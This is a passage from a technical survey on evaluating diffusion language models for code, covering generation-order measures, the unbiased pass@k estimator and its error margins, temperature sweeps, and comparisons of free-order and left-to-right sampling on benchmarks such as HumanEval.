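$C$ is the number of pairs that the sampler fills left to right, $D$ is the number it fills right to left, and $n$ is the number of positions. For the order 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 5, tau is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. Within blocks, tau was above 0.8 for mathematics, reasoning and code. It dropped in the final block in every subject area. Zhong and colleagues interpret this drop as the model placing the end-of-text token and then filling in the text before it.

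They prefer tau because AR-ness depends on the choice of $k$ and mixes order with the number of tokens filled per step. Their version of tau still partly mixes the two, because positions filled in the same step count as neither left to right nor right to left, which pulls the score towards 0. A sampler that fills a 32-token block from left to right, four tokens at a time, has a tau of only 0.90.

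Blocks distort the scores in the other direction. Sarkar, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule-Calibrated Commitment Order in Blockwise Masked Diffusion Language Models*, worked out the size of the effect for Spearman's rank correlation between a token's position and its turn in the generation order. For $N$ positions in blocks of size $B$, with one token per step:

$$\rho = \frac{N^2 - B^2}{N^2 - 1} + \frac{B^2 - 1}{N^2 - 1}\,\bar{r}$$

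Here $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation inside the blocks, the only part that the model's confidence can influence. With 256 positions in blocks of 64, a random order inside each block still gives an expected overall correlation of 0.94, and reversing the order inside each block gives 0.875.

On 500 mathematics and code problems, LLaDA's overall correlation at temperature zero was 0.98 with blocks of 64 tokens and 0.91 with blocks of 128. The correlations inside the blocks were 0.75 and 0.66. LLaDA does tend to generate from left to right inside blocks, where the order isn't fixed, but the overall correlations greatly overstate this tendency. Blocks also inflate AR-ness. A random order within 32-token blocks has a global AR-ness of about 0.13 at $k = 1$, about ten times that of a random order over 512 positions without blocks.

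### Comparing the order between runs

AR-ness measures only how far a single run departs from left-to-right order. A more basic limitation for pass@k is therefore that it can't show whether the order differs between runs. A model that always filled its 512 positions in the same scrambled order would score close to 0. A fall in AR-ness is thus compatible with more variety between runs, but isn't evidence of it. Gong and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the order has become more random, but flattened token distributions alone could also cause it.

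To test directly whether the generation order varies between runs, an evaluator can sample several answers to the same problem, list the step at which each position was filled, and compute the rank correlation between the lists for every pair of runs. The average correlation is 1 if the order never changes and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A model that always uses the same scrambled order would score 1, because its order does not vary between runs.

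Padding and blocks can distort this comparison too. Sarkar and colleagues' formula also applies to pairs of runs, with $\bar{r}$ as the correlation between the two runs inside each block. With 256 positions in blocks of 32, two runs whose orders are unrelated inside every block would still have an expected overall correlation of 0.98. It's better to compute the correlation inside each block and then average.

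Generation orders are also hard to compare across answers because the same position can hold different content. Position 40, for example, may hold a loop in one answer and a comment in another. Once the texts diverge, the order may differ only because the words do. Comparing only the first few steps reduces this problem.

*Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (Jeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the generation order varies between runs using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one order into another, relative to length. The sampler first chose the position whose most likely token had the highest probability, then drew a token there. The average distance between runs was 0.45 on GSM8K and 0.39 on HumanEval. As with the entropy rule, every run on a problem starts at the same position, and the orders diverge only because the runs draw different tokens. When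 the sampler instead started at the most uncertain position and drew that one token at a higher temperature, the distance rose to 0.52 on both tests.

Generating tokens in a different order doesn't guarantee different wording. Jeon and colleagues report that low-confidence remasking varies the order between runs, but in LLaDA at a temperature of 1.2, only about 1% of the tokens it kept were not the network's most probable ones for their positions. When the sampler chose the position before the token, the figure was over 36%.

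A single run may still give some information about how much runs vary. Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, ran LLaDA and Dream models 20 times on each question and recorded how early each run settled the tokens of its answer. The runs nearly always agreed on the final answer when the tokens settled early, but only sometimes when they settled late. The study compared final answers rather than generation orders, so whether AR-ness similarly predicts how much the order varies between runs remains to be tested.

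### Whether a different order produces a different program

For pass@k, a new order is useful only if it leads to a different answer. Kim and colleagues tested this by comparing programs written in different orders by the same model. They turned each program into a tree of its loops, branches and expressions, ignoring variable names, and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. A similarity of 1 means identical trees. They compared each program with the most similar of 32 programs that the model had written from left to right. These are the averages on HumanEval when both programs passed the tests:

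| Model | Highest probability first | Lowest entropy first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder, base | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| DiffuCoder, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The models can write correct programs with a different structure, as they did when generating in random order, but the confidence-based rules mostly led to programs that left-to-right generation also produces. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench v5, Dream-Coder's correct programs were less similar to the left-to-right ones, but confidence-based order still gave a higher similarity than random order (0.76 versus 0.61). A version of LLaDA with a separate component trained to choose the order also stayed close to left to right, with a similarity of 0.97 on HumanEval.

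The table doesn't show how similar a fresh left-to-right program would be to the other 32. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 0.91 is lower than the usual similarity between left-to-right samples. Kim and colleagues also ran DiffuCoder and Dream at a temperature of 0.2, where DiffuCoder's order is much closer to left to right than at 1.0. Repeating the comparison at 1.2 would show whether moving further from left-to-right order at high temperatures leads to different programs or to the same programs with their tokens generated in a different order.

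## Estimating pass@k and choosing the temperature

Two papers can report different pass@10 scores for the same model because they drew different numbers of attempts or picked the sampling temperature differently. An evaluator therefore needs an estimate of pass@k that doesn't depend on the number of attempts, and a fair way to choose the temperature.

### The unbiased estimator

The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to generate ten attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, pointed out that this count can vary a lot from one run to the next. They instead generated $n$ attempts at each problem, with $n$ larger than $k$, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

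$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random all fail. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

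Substituting the observed success rate of 20% into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives 0.67, but this estimator is biased. The formula is exact when $p$ is the true rate. Two successes in ten only give an estimate of that rate, and the errors in the estimate don't average out once they pass through the formula. The table shows the resulting bias when the true rate is 20% and the true pass@5 is therefore 0.67.

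| Successes in 10 attempts | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 5 or more | 3% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because pass@5 rises steeply at low success rates and then levels off, so a lucky run raises the estimate by less than an unlucky run lowers it. Chen and colleagues explain the same bias by noting that the plug-in formula amounts to drawing $k$ attempts from the pool with replacement, so it can count one failure several times.

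Their proof that the other estimator has no bias is short. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution with success rate $p$, and the binomial coefficients combine so that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right] = (1-p)^k\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{m}{j}p^j(1-p)^{m-j} = (1-p)^k$$

Here $m = n-k$, and the sum equals 1 because it adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with $m$ trials. The result holds for any $n \geq k$, so scores are comparable across papers that use different numbers of attempts. Scores from the plug-in formula aren't comparable in this way because the formula's bias depends on $n$. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when $n$ is more than five times $k$, so a model can seem to improve just because it was sampled more.

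The binomial coefficients get very large ($\binom{200}{100}$ has 59 digits), so software usually computes the fraction as a product:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

For the example above, this is 4/9 × 5/10, or 0.22.

The estimator assumes that the $n$ attempts are complete and independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmark code that breaks this assumption by treating the unit tests for a single program as the attempts. That code gives a pass@5 of 0.976 to a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests and 1.000 to one that passes 2 of 5, although neither program works. In the paper's simulated benchmark, the error produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 where the correct values were between 0 and 0.13.

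### How many attempts to draw

When $n$ equals $k$, the estimator gives each problem a score of 0 or 1, as the simple count does. Extra attempts reduce the noise. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, recommends setting $n$ to between two and four times $k$. To support this, it calculates a worst-case 95% margin of error for the whole benchmark by assuming that every problem has the success rate at which the estimator varies most. For the 974 problems of MBPP, the margins are 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points in its two settings.

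HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its margins are wider. For pass@10, the same calculation gives 7.7 points with 10 attempts per problem, 5.0 points with 20, and 3.4 points with 40. Real margins are smaller because real problems don't all have the worst possible success rate. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the variance for a single set of $k$ attempts at each of $N$ problems:

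$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(1-S_i), \qquad S_i = 1-(1-p_i)^k$$

Problems that the model almost always or almost never solves within $k$ attempts add almost no noise to the pass@$k$ estimate. At $k = 10$, the noise comes mainly from problems with per-attempt success rates between a few percent and about 20%.

These margins cover only the random variation between samples on a fixed set of problems. A different set of 164 problems would give a different score even with unlimited attempts. To generalize beyond the benchmark, an evaluator can estimate this variation by bootstrapping, recomputing the score many times on problems drawn at random, with replacement, from the original set. Formulas based on the normal distribution are less reliable here. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) cites evidence that they give intervals of the wrong width on small benchmarks, and it recommends a Bayesian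 method that treats the unknown success probability as having a distribution.

More attempts also make it safer to call a problem unsolved. If a problem has no successes in 10 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper limit). If it has none in 200 attempts, the limit falls to about 1.5%.

### What a single attempt hides

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's pass@10 is 99.9% and the second's is still 50%.

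Real models fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues published three HumanEval problems that their largest model, Codex-12B, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, for an average pass@1 of 36%. Over ten attempts, the model would almost certainly solve the first problem, and would have an 84% chance of solving the second and a 5% chance of solving the third, for an average pass@10 of 63%. Putting the average pass@1 into $1-(1-p)^{10}$ would give 99%. Uneven difficulty always makes the true pass@k lower than the value calculated from the average pass@1, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k for each problem before they average.

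Uneven difficulty also explains how a higher temperature can lower pass@1 and raise pass@10. For example, at a low temperature, a model might always solve half the problems in a benchmark and never solve the others. A higher temperature might lower its success rate to 70% on each easy problem and raise it to 10% on each hard one. Pass@1 would fall from 50% to 40%, but pass@10 would rise from 50% to 83%, because ten attempts at an easy problem would almost always include a success, and ten attempts at a hard one would include a success 65% of the time.

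Greedy decoding never benefits from this, since it repeats one answer and its pass@k curve is flat.

### DiffuCoder's temperature sweep

Gong and colleagues tested DiffuCoder at seven temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and plotted pass@k for $k$ from 1 to 10. At low temperatures, pass@1 was high but further attempts added little. These are their main figures for HumanEval and for HumanEval+, which has the same problems with stricter tests:

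| Model and test | Pass@1 at 0.2 | Pass@1 at 1.0 | Pass@10 at 1.0 | Pass@1 at 1.2 | Pass@10 at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, HumanEval | 67.1% | 55.2% | 87.8% | – | – |
| Base, HumanEval+ | 60.4% | 50.0% | 79.9% | – | – |
| Instruction-tuned, HumanEval | 72.0% | 50.4% | 82.9% | 47.7% | 86.0% |
| Instruction-tuned, HumanEval+ | 65.2% | 45.7% | 77.4% | 43.7% | 81.1% |

The results match the pattern in the imagined benchmark. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the base model's pass@1 by 12 points, but ten attempts at 1.0 solved 34 more HumanEval problems than one attempt at 0.2. The problems clearly differ in difficulty. If every problem had a success rate of 55.2%, pass@10 would be above 99.9%, but the base model failed all ten attempts on 20 problems.

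Every pass@10 score in the table corresponds to a whole number of solved problems, such as 144 out of 164 for 87.8%. This suggests that Gong and colleagues drew only ten attempts per problem, the minimum for pass@10. If so, each score has a margin of error of up to about 5 or 6 points from random sampling alone. The gain over single attempts is well outside this range, but the difference between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 is not. On HumanEval, the instruction-tuned model solved 136 problems at 1.0 and 141 at 1.2, which is too small a gap to show that 1.2 is better, although Gong and colleagues report the same trend in their reinforcement learning runs.

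Left-to-right models also benefit from higher temperatures when they get many attempts. For a left-to-right model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. *Hot or Cold?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 increased CodeGen-2B's pass@15 on HumanEval from 32.3% to 43.9%. *DOCE* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports that CodeLlama-7B solved the most HumanEval+ problems in 50 attempts at even higher temperatures, between 1.6 and 1.8. At 1.6, its pass@1 was 30.2% and its pass@50 was 76.2%.

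These models always write from left to right, so their gains come entirely from more varied tokens. A few tokens may account for much of the effect. Zhu and colleagues used a higher temperature only for the first token of each block of code, which determines what kind of statement comes next, and a lower one everywhere else. With CodeGeeX-13B, this raised pass@15 on HumanEval from 36.0% at the best single temperature to 40.9%.

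DiffuCoder's temperature sweep changes both the choice of tokens and the order they are generated in, so it can't show which change produced the gain. That would require experiments that vary one while holding the other fixed.

### Temperature sweeps on other diffusion models

The best temperature varies widely between diffusion models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation*, tested several models at temperatures from 0 to 2, with five runs at each setting. The table shows pass@1 followed by pass@5, in percent. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with further training on preferences, and the DiffuCoder here is the version after reinforcement learning. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming competition problems.

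| Model and test | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5, HumanEval | 42.1 / 42.1 | 45.5 / 50.9 | 44.8 / 54.4 | 43.0 / 55.6 | 41.2 / 60.2 | 29.1 / 54.3 | 7.6 / 22.7 |
| DiffuCoder, HumanEval | 61.6 / 61.6 | 66.5 / 66.5 | 69.5 / 69.5 | 65.8 / 67.4 | 61.8 / 67.4 | 60.2 / 68.4 | 59.3 / 68.9 |
| Dream-Coder, HumanEval | 59.8 / 59.8 | 75.0 / 75.0 | 69.5 / 70.0 | 50.5 / 53.8 | 39.5 / 48.8 | 42.3 / 57.6 | 48.5 / 70.2 |
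| LLaDA-1.5, LiveCodeBench | 6.2 / 6.2 | 6.2 / 8.0 | 6.8 / 10.0 | 7.0 / 12.3 | 6.5 / 13.3 | 3.8 / 8.3 | 0.4 / 1.5 |
| Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 5.3 / 5.3 | 12.0 / 12.0 | 9.9 / 10.3 | 7.0 / 8.0 | 5.5 / 10.6 | 4.3 / 11.2 | 1.4 / 4.3 |

On HumanEval, LLaDA-1.5 follows the usual pattern of needing a higher temperature for larger k, with pass@1 peaking at 0.2 and pass@5 at 1.2. The pass@5 peak is clear, since the standard deviation across runs was only about 1 point, but the pass@1 peak is uncertain because the scores at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 lie within 2.5 points of one another, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.0. On LiveCodeBench, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 more than doubled LLaDA-1.5's pass@5 and left its pass@1 almost unchanged.

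Dream-Coder's best pass@5 on LiveCodeBench is 12.0%, at temperature 0.2. Its pass@1 at that temperature is also 12.0%, so a single attempt at 0.2 did better than five attempts at any other temperature tested. This might not hold for more attempts. At 1.6, the score rose from 4.3% with one attempt to 11.2% with five, so by the tenth attempt it would probably overtake the score at 0.2, which stayed at 12.0%.

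Variety between attempts can't explain the jump between temperatures 0 and 0.2. Dream-Coder's HumanEval score rose from 59.8% to 75.0%, but its attempts at 0.2 all had the same results. A change in generation order may have caused the gain. Dream's sampler divides the scores by the temperature before it ranks positions, which it can't do at a temperature of exactly 0. The two settings could therefore rank positions differently even if both always pick the most likely tokens. This would also fit the absence of such a jump in LLaDA, whose sampler ranks positions by the original probabilities. Li and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Whatever it is, a greedy score can be a poor guide to how these models perform at a low temperature, even on a single attempt.

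In Gong and colleagues' sweep, DiffuCoder before reinforcement learning solved 86.0% of HumanEval with ten attempts at temperature 1.2. The DiffuCoder row in the table is for the model after reinforcement learning, which solved 67.4% with five attempts at 1.2, less than with a single attempt at 0.4. The number of attempts and perhaps the sampler settings differ, but reinforcement learning may also have made the attempts more alike, since Gong and colleagues found signs that it sharpened the token probabilities. Higher temperatures still helped the trained model in other programming languages. On C++ versions of the HumanEval problems, for example, its pass@5 rose from 44.5% at 0.2 to 56.1% at 1.6. Most of DiffuCoder's training focused on Python, so its outputs may vary less in Python than in other languages.

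### Running a sweep

The best temperature depends on $k$, so an evaluator has to choose it separately for each $k$. The evaluator can reuse the same samples for this, because 40 attempts per problem at each temperature give unbiased estimates of pass@$k$ for every $k$ up to 40.

Some researchers skip the sweep and use fixed temperatures. *MultiPL-E* (2022), a benchmark that translates Python problems into other languages, uses 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@10 and pass@100. These values suited the left-to-right models of the time, but for LLaDA-1.5 on HumanEval, using 0.8 instead of 1.2 would lower the measured pass@5 by 4.6 points. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which introduced HumanEval+, instead drew 200 programs at each of four temperatures and reported the best result for each $k$ along with its temperature.

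The temperature range has to be wide enough for the scores to fall at both ends. Even then, a sweep can miss a recovery at higher temperatures. Dream-Coder's pass@5 on HumanEval fell steadily as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.2, but recovered to 70.2% at 2.0. The other sampler settings, including top-p, should stay fixed during a sweep and be listed in the report. The CodeLlama results at temperature 1.6 used a top-p of 0.95, and without that cutoff, the same temperature could produce much worse text.

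Picking the best of several noisy scores makes a model look better than it is. If seven temperatures were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be 2.7 points too high on average. Gong and colleagues chose the best of three temperatures for each model when they compared versions of DiffuCoder after training, which introduces the same kind of bias, though a smaller one. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the temperature on one set of problems and reporting the score on another. On a benchmark as small as HumanEval, it makes sense to split the problems in half, choose a temperature on each half, score it on the other, and average the two results.

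The held-out problems should come from the same kind of task, because the best temperature can change with the task. Dream-Coder's pass@5 peaked at a temperature of 0.2 on the C++, Java and Go versions of HumanEval but at 1.2 on the JavaScript version, where pass@5 rose from 51.8% to 64.0%.

A full sweep of seven temperatures, with 40 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, requires almost 46,000 attempts. Li and colleagues measured that DiffuCoder took 39.5 seconds to write a 512-token answer in 512 forward passes. At that speed, the sweep would take about 500 hours if the model wrote the answers one at a time. It takes less compute to start with a few attempts at widely spaced temperatures, and then draw many more at the promising ones, on problems that weren't used to choose them.

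It is best to report the whole pass@k curve for each temperature, because the curves can cross. Zhu and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.4 gave CodeGen-2B its best pass@5 (33.4%), whereas 0.8 gave the best pass@10 and pass@15. Reporting only one of these scores would have misrepresented the effect of temperature. For reinforcement learning, the most relevant $k$ is the one closest to the number of rollouts in a group. Gong and colleagues trained with ten rollouts per problem at a temperature of 1.2, so pass@10 at 1.2 estimates how often a group would have contained at least one success at the start of training.

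An evaluator should compare two settings on each problem individually, since this removes the noise from differences in difficulty. Li and colleagues compared remasking rules this way. On HumanEval, LLaDA solved 57 problems with low-confidence remasking that it had failed with random remasking, and failed 4 that it had solved.

### Counting forward passes

Pass@k ignores how long an attempt takes. This is reasonable for a temperature sweep in which each attempt uses a fixed number of forward passes, but misleading when attempts take longer at some settings than at others.

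Suppose one setting solves a problem in 30% of attempts and takes 256 forward passes per attempt, while another solves it in 12% and takes 64. With four attempts each, the slower setting has a 76% chance of success and the faster one has 40%. But the slower setting uses 1,024 passes for its four attempts. The faster setting can make 16 attempts with that many passes, which raises its chance to 87%. A fair comparison plots pass@k against total forward passes, which is $k$ times the average number per attempt.

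Dividing the pass rate by the number of passes favours fast, inaccurate attempts. With 512 passes per answer, the DiffuCoder that Li and colleagues tested solved 61.6% of HumanEval, or 0.12 percentage points per pass. With 8 passes it solved 28.7%, or 3.6 points per pass, about thirty times as much. The ratio doesn't show whether 64 of the 8-pass attempts, which also use 512 passes in total, would together solve more than 61.6% of the problems. They would not if they kept failing on the same hard problems. Only the pass@k curve at 8 passes can show how many they would solve.

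In the same measurements, DiffuCoder solved 62.2% of problems with 256 passes per attempt, about the same as with 512, so an evaluator could draw twice as many attempts with the same compute. LLaDA-1.5's score fell by more than 7 points with the same change, so each model needs to be tested separately.

The number of forward passes is a good measure of computation only within one model and one answer length. A diffusion model usually recomputes the whole answer at every pass, whereas a left-to-right model can store and reuse its work on earlier tokens, so each of its passes takes much less computation. Computing time on the same hardware is a better measure for comparing the two kinds of model.

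## Comparing free order with left-to-right order

Ni and colleagues tested how the freedom to choose an order affects pass@k by changing only the order and keeping the model and temperature fixed. Left-to-right generation solved more problems over many attempts, although free order usually did slightly better on a single attempt. Two groups replied in September 2026. Neither disputes the measurement, but both found samplers that close most or all of the gap while keeping some freedom of order.

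### One model, two orders

Ni and colleagues sampled LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream on the four standard benchmarks. For free order they used low-confidence remasking within blocks of 32 tokens. For left-to-right order, the sampler always filled the leftmost masked position. Both used a temperature of 0.6, answers of up to 256 tokens and one token per forward pass. They also ran LLaDA in a fully random order. The table gives LLaDA's pass@1 followed by its pass@128, in percent:

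| Test | Free order | Left to right | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 / 97.0 | 78.0 / 99.0 | 43.3 / 97.5 |
| MATH-500 | 30.4 / 71.4 | 27.9 / 75.6 | 14.1 / 70.6 |
| MBPP | 40.7 / 67.1 | 34.9 / 78.7 | 15.0 / 71.8 |
| HumanEval | 40.5 / 67.1 | 34.5 / 83.0 | 12.4 / 64.9 |

On HumanEval, free order leads left-to-right order by 6 points with one attempt but trails it by 16 points with 128 attempts, the widest gap of the four benchmarks. On GSM8K, where both orders eventually solve nearly everything, the gap is only 2 points. The other two models showed the same pattern. Olausson and colleagues also found weak gains from repeated attempts under low-confidence remasking.

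Free order could still be useful if it solved problems that left-to-right order didn't. To check, Ni and colleagues made 1,024 attempts at each HumanEval problem in each order. LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems (35 of 164) only when writing left to right, and 0.6% (one problem) only in free order. A problem that the model failed 1,024 times probably has a success rate below 0.3%, though it may still be solvable. The near absence of problems solved only in free order fits Kim and colleagues' finding in *From Interface to Inference* that confidence-based rules mostly lead to programs that left-to-right generation also produces.

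The size of the loss also depends on how much freedom the sampler has. Ni and colleagues varied the block size on HumanEval, from 1 (strictly left to right) upwards, and pass@8, pass@32 and pass@128 all fell steadily as the blocks grew. The loss therefore can't be explained by something peculiar to block size 1.

Random order has a different weakness, because the sampler often has to choose a token before the text around it exists, such as the thirtieth token when only the first is in place. One of LLaDA's random-order answers contained a formula with missing numbers and stray operators. On code, random order's single-attempt accuracy is about a third of that of free order with low-confidence remasking. But free order gains so little from repeated attempts that, after 128 of them, random order came within about 2 points of it on three tests and beat it by almost 5 on MBPP.

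### What happens at a fork

Ni and colleagues attribute the flat curve to how free order treats fork tokens. In written reasoning, these are often connectives such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since". Such words dominated the list of tokens that LLaDA's free-order sampler skipped most often on MATH-500.

Suppose a problem asks for the price of 12 pens when a pack of 3 costs $2. After an opening sentence, the network might give a probability of 50% to "Since", which leads to counting packs, 30% to "First", which leads to finding the price of one pen, and 20% to "Let", which leads to writing an equation. A left-to-right sampler has to draw this word before it can continue, so at a temperature of 1 half the attempts don't count packs.

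A free-order sampler leaves the position masked because the model is more confident about other positions. It fills in "12 pens", then "4 packs". By the time it returns, only "Since" fits the rest of the sentence. Its probability is perhaps 97%, and the entropy at that position has fallen from 1.03 to about 0.15. Ni and colleagues call this entropy degradation. They measured the entropy of 26 connectives and similar words when the sampler filled them in, and found it consistently lower in free order than in left-to-right order.

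Average entropy over all tokens, however, was about the same in both orders. This complicates the explanation. If the network's predictions are consistent with one another, the total uncertainty of an answer is the same for any order $\pi$:

$$H(x_1,\dots,x_L) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} H\big(x_{\pi(t)} \mid x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(t-1)}\big)$$

In the example, some token had to determine that the answer would count packs. If the sampler filled in "4 packs" before "Since", that token was "packs", and at a temperature of 1 half the attempts should have drawn something else there. Postponing a fork moves the uncertainty to other tokens without removing it.

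Real networks aren't perfectly consistent. At a temperature of 0.6, the order also affects how much variety the sharpening removes, and free order can leave more or less variety than left-to-right order. Neither point obviously explains a loss as large and regular as the one on HumanEval.

### Free order or the filter on unusual tokens

Jeon and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the way low-confidence remasking filters out unusual tokens. The same filter can eliminate whole solutions. They consider ten possible answers of 128 tokens that differ at every position. The most likely answer has a probability of 20%, and the other nine share the remaining 80%, so ordinary sampling would pick one of the nine four times out of five. Low-confidence remasking picks one of them only if none of the 128 positions draws a token from the most likely answer, which has a probability of $0.8^{128}$,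 or about four in ten trillion. Real solutions share many tokens, so the effect on them is much weaker. But in LLaDA, the tokens that remasking kept typically had probabilities above 0.9 at every temperature tested, even when many of the initial draws were far less likely.

Replacing low-confidence remasking with position-first sampling separates the effect of the filter from the effect of the order. Position-first sampling selects the position whose most likely token has the highest probability and keeps whatever token it draws there. With this change, pass@k rose to about the left-to-right level on all four benchmarks, for both LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, with 64 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.6. Because position-first sampling still postpones uncertain positions, most of the gap in the original comparison seems to come from the filter rather than from postponement.

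One earlier result only partly fits this explanation. Ni and colleagues also tried rules based on entropy and on the margin between the two most likely tokens. In Dream's code, these rules don't filter out unusual draws. On HumanEval, both did better than low-confidence remasking over many attempts but still worse than left-to-right order. The implementations may differ, and Ni and colleagues made more attempts, but postponement may also have a smaller harmful effect of its own. Measuring the entropy at fork tokens under position-first sampling would help to show whether it does.

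Jeon and colleagues then found a sampler that achieved higher pass@k than left-to-right order, most clearly on GSM8K and HumanEval. It starts at the most uncertain position in the block, draws one token there at a temperature of 0.9, and continues with position-first sampling at 0.6. Of the HumanEval problems that greedy decoding failed to solve, this sampler solved 69.7% within 64 attempts, compared with 54.5% for left-to-right order. Raising the temperature of the first token to 0.9 in left-to-right generation made little difference, so the gain came largely from where the sampler started.

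The other response is to leave the generation order mostly free and restrict it only where the model's confidence is low. *Fork-dLLM* (Frković, Jazbec and Naesseth, 2026) starts from a common fast sampler that keeps every prediction above a confidence threshold. When no prediction passes the threshold, the original sampler keeps the most confident one, while *Fork-dLLM* fills the leftmost masked position.

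In LLaDA's answers to HumanEval, the steps at which nothing passed the threshold produced about an eighth of the tokens but nearly half of the total entropy. On MATH-500, the words the new sampler chose most often at such steps included "Since", "First" and "Thus". With this change, LLaDA and Dream matched the pass@k of left-to-right order using a third to half as many forward passes.

LLaDA did worse on HumanEval when, at the uncertain steps, Frković and colleagues filled a random position or the one with the highest entropy instead of the leftmost one. Sampling early at an uncertain position isn't enough if the sampler does it repeatedly without the preceding text, although Jeon and colleagues' results suggest that doing it once at the start can help.

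Even the unmodified fast sampler came close to matching the performance of left-to-right order once Frković and colleagues tuned its threshold and temperature together. They tuned the samplers on HumanEval with LLaDA but kept the left-to-right temperature at 0.6, which gives the tuned samplers some advantage on that benchmark. The same settings also worked well on the other three benchmarks.

### Temperature and the DiffuCoder result

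A temperature of 0.6 might suit left-to-right order better than free order. Ni and colleagues checked this by varying the temperature for LLaDA on HumanEval, with up to 256 attempts per problem. Left-to-right order did best at around 0.6 and got worse above 1.0, while free order did best at a higher temperature.

At temperatures near 1.0, left-to-right order overtook free order only at a fairly large $k$. A comparison at those temperatures could therefore favor free order with ten attempts but left-to-right order with 256. When each order was used at its best temperature, left-to-right order still improved more with further attempts.

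Ni and colleagues suggest that high temperatures damage tokens that have to be exact, such as code syntax. Jeon and colleagues found that the few unusual tokens low-confidence remasking keeps at temperature 1.2 mostly appear when only two or three masked positions remain in a block. By then the surrounding text is in place, so an unusual token is probably more likely to break the line it is in than to start a new approach.

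All this may seem to contradict DiffuCoder, where Gong and colleagues found that a higher temperature made the order less left-to-right and raised pass@10. It would be easy to conclude that moving away from left-to-right order caused the gain. But the two groups changed different things:

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed fixed | Effect on pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Temperature, from 0.2 to 1.2 | Free order | Rose |
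| Ni and colleagues | Order, from left-to-right to free | Temperature, at 0.6 | Fell for large $k$ |

Free order can improve greatly at a higher temperature and still solve fewer problems than left-to-right order, as it did in LLaDA when Ni and colleagues varied both temperature and order. The rise in DiffuCoder's pass@10 shows that its low-temperature answers missed problems it could solve, but the model may not have needed free order to solve them.

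Gong and colleagues may still be right that variety in generation order contributes to the gain within free order. Jeon and colleagues raised LLaDA's temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 on HumanEval, using low-confidence remasking, and compared pairs of answers to the same problem. The average distance between their generation orders rose from 0.33 to 0.45, and the share of positions holding different tokens rose from 56% to 76%, although nearly every token kept was still the one the network gave the highest probability when it was chosen. Pairs that differed more in order also differed more in text, with a correlation above 0.9.

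Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that order is a major source of the variety that remains under low-confidence remasking. The correlation can't establish that order causes the variety, since different words also lead to different orders. The share of differing positions exaggerates the variety, because one extra word near the beginning shifts everything after it.

Ni and colleagues didn't test DiffuCoder, and Gong and colleagues' curves stop at ten attempts, where free order may still be ahead at high temperatures. An evaluator could test whether DiffuCoder's gain depends on free order by running the model at block size 1 and at its usual setting, each at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.2, with a hundred or more attempts per problem.

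### Tasks where choosing the order helps

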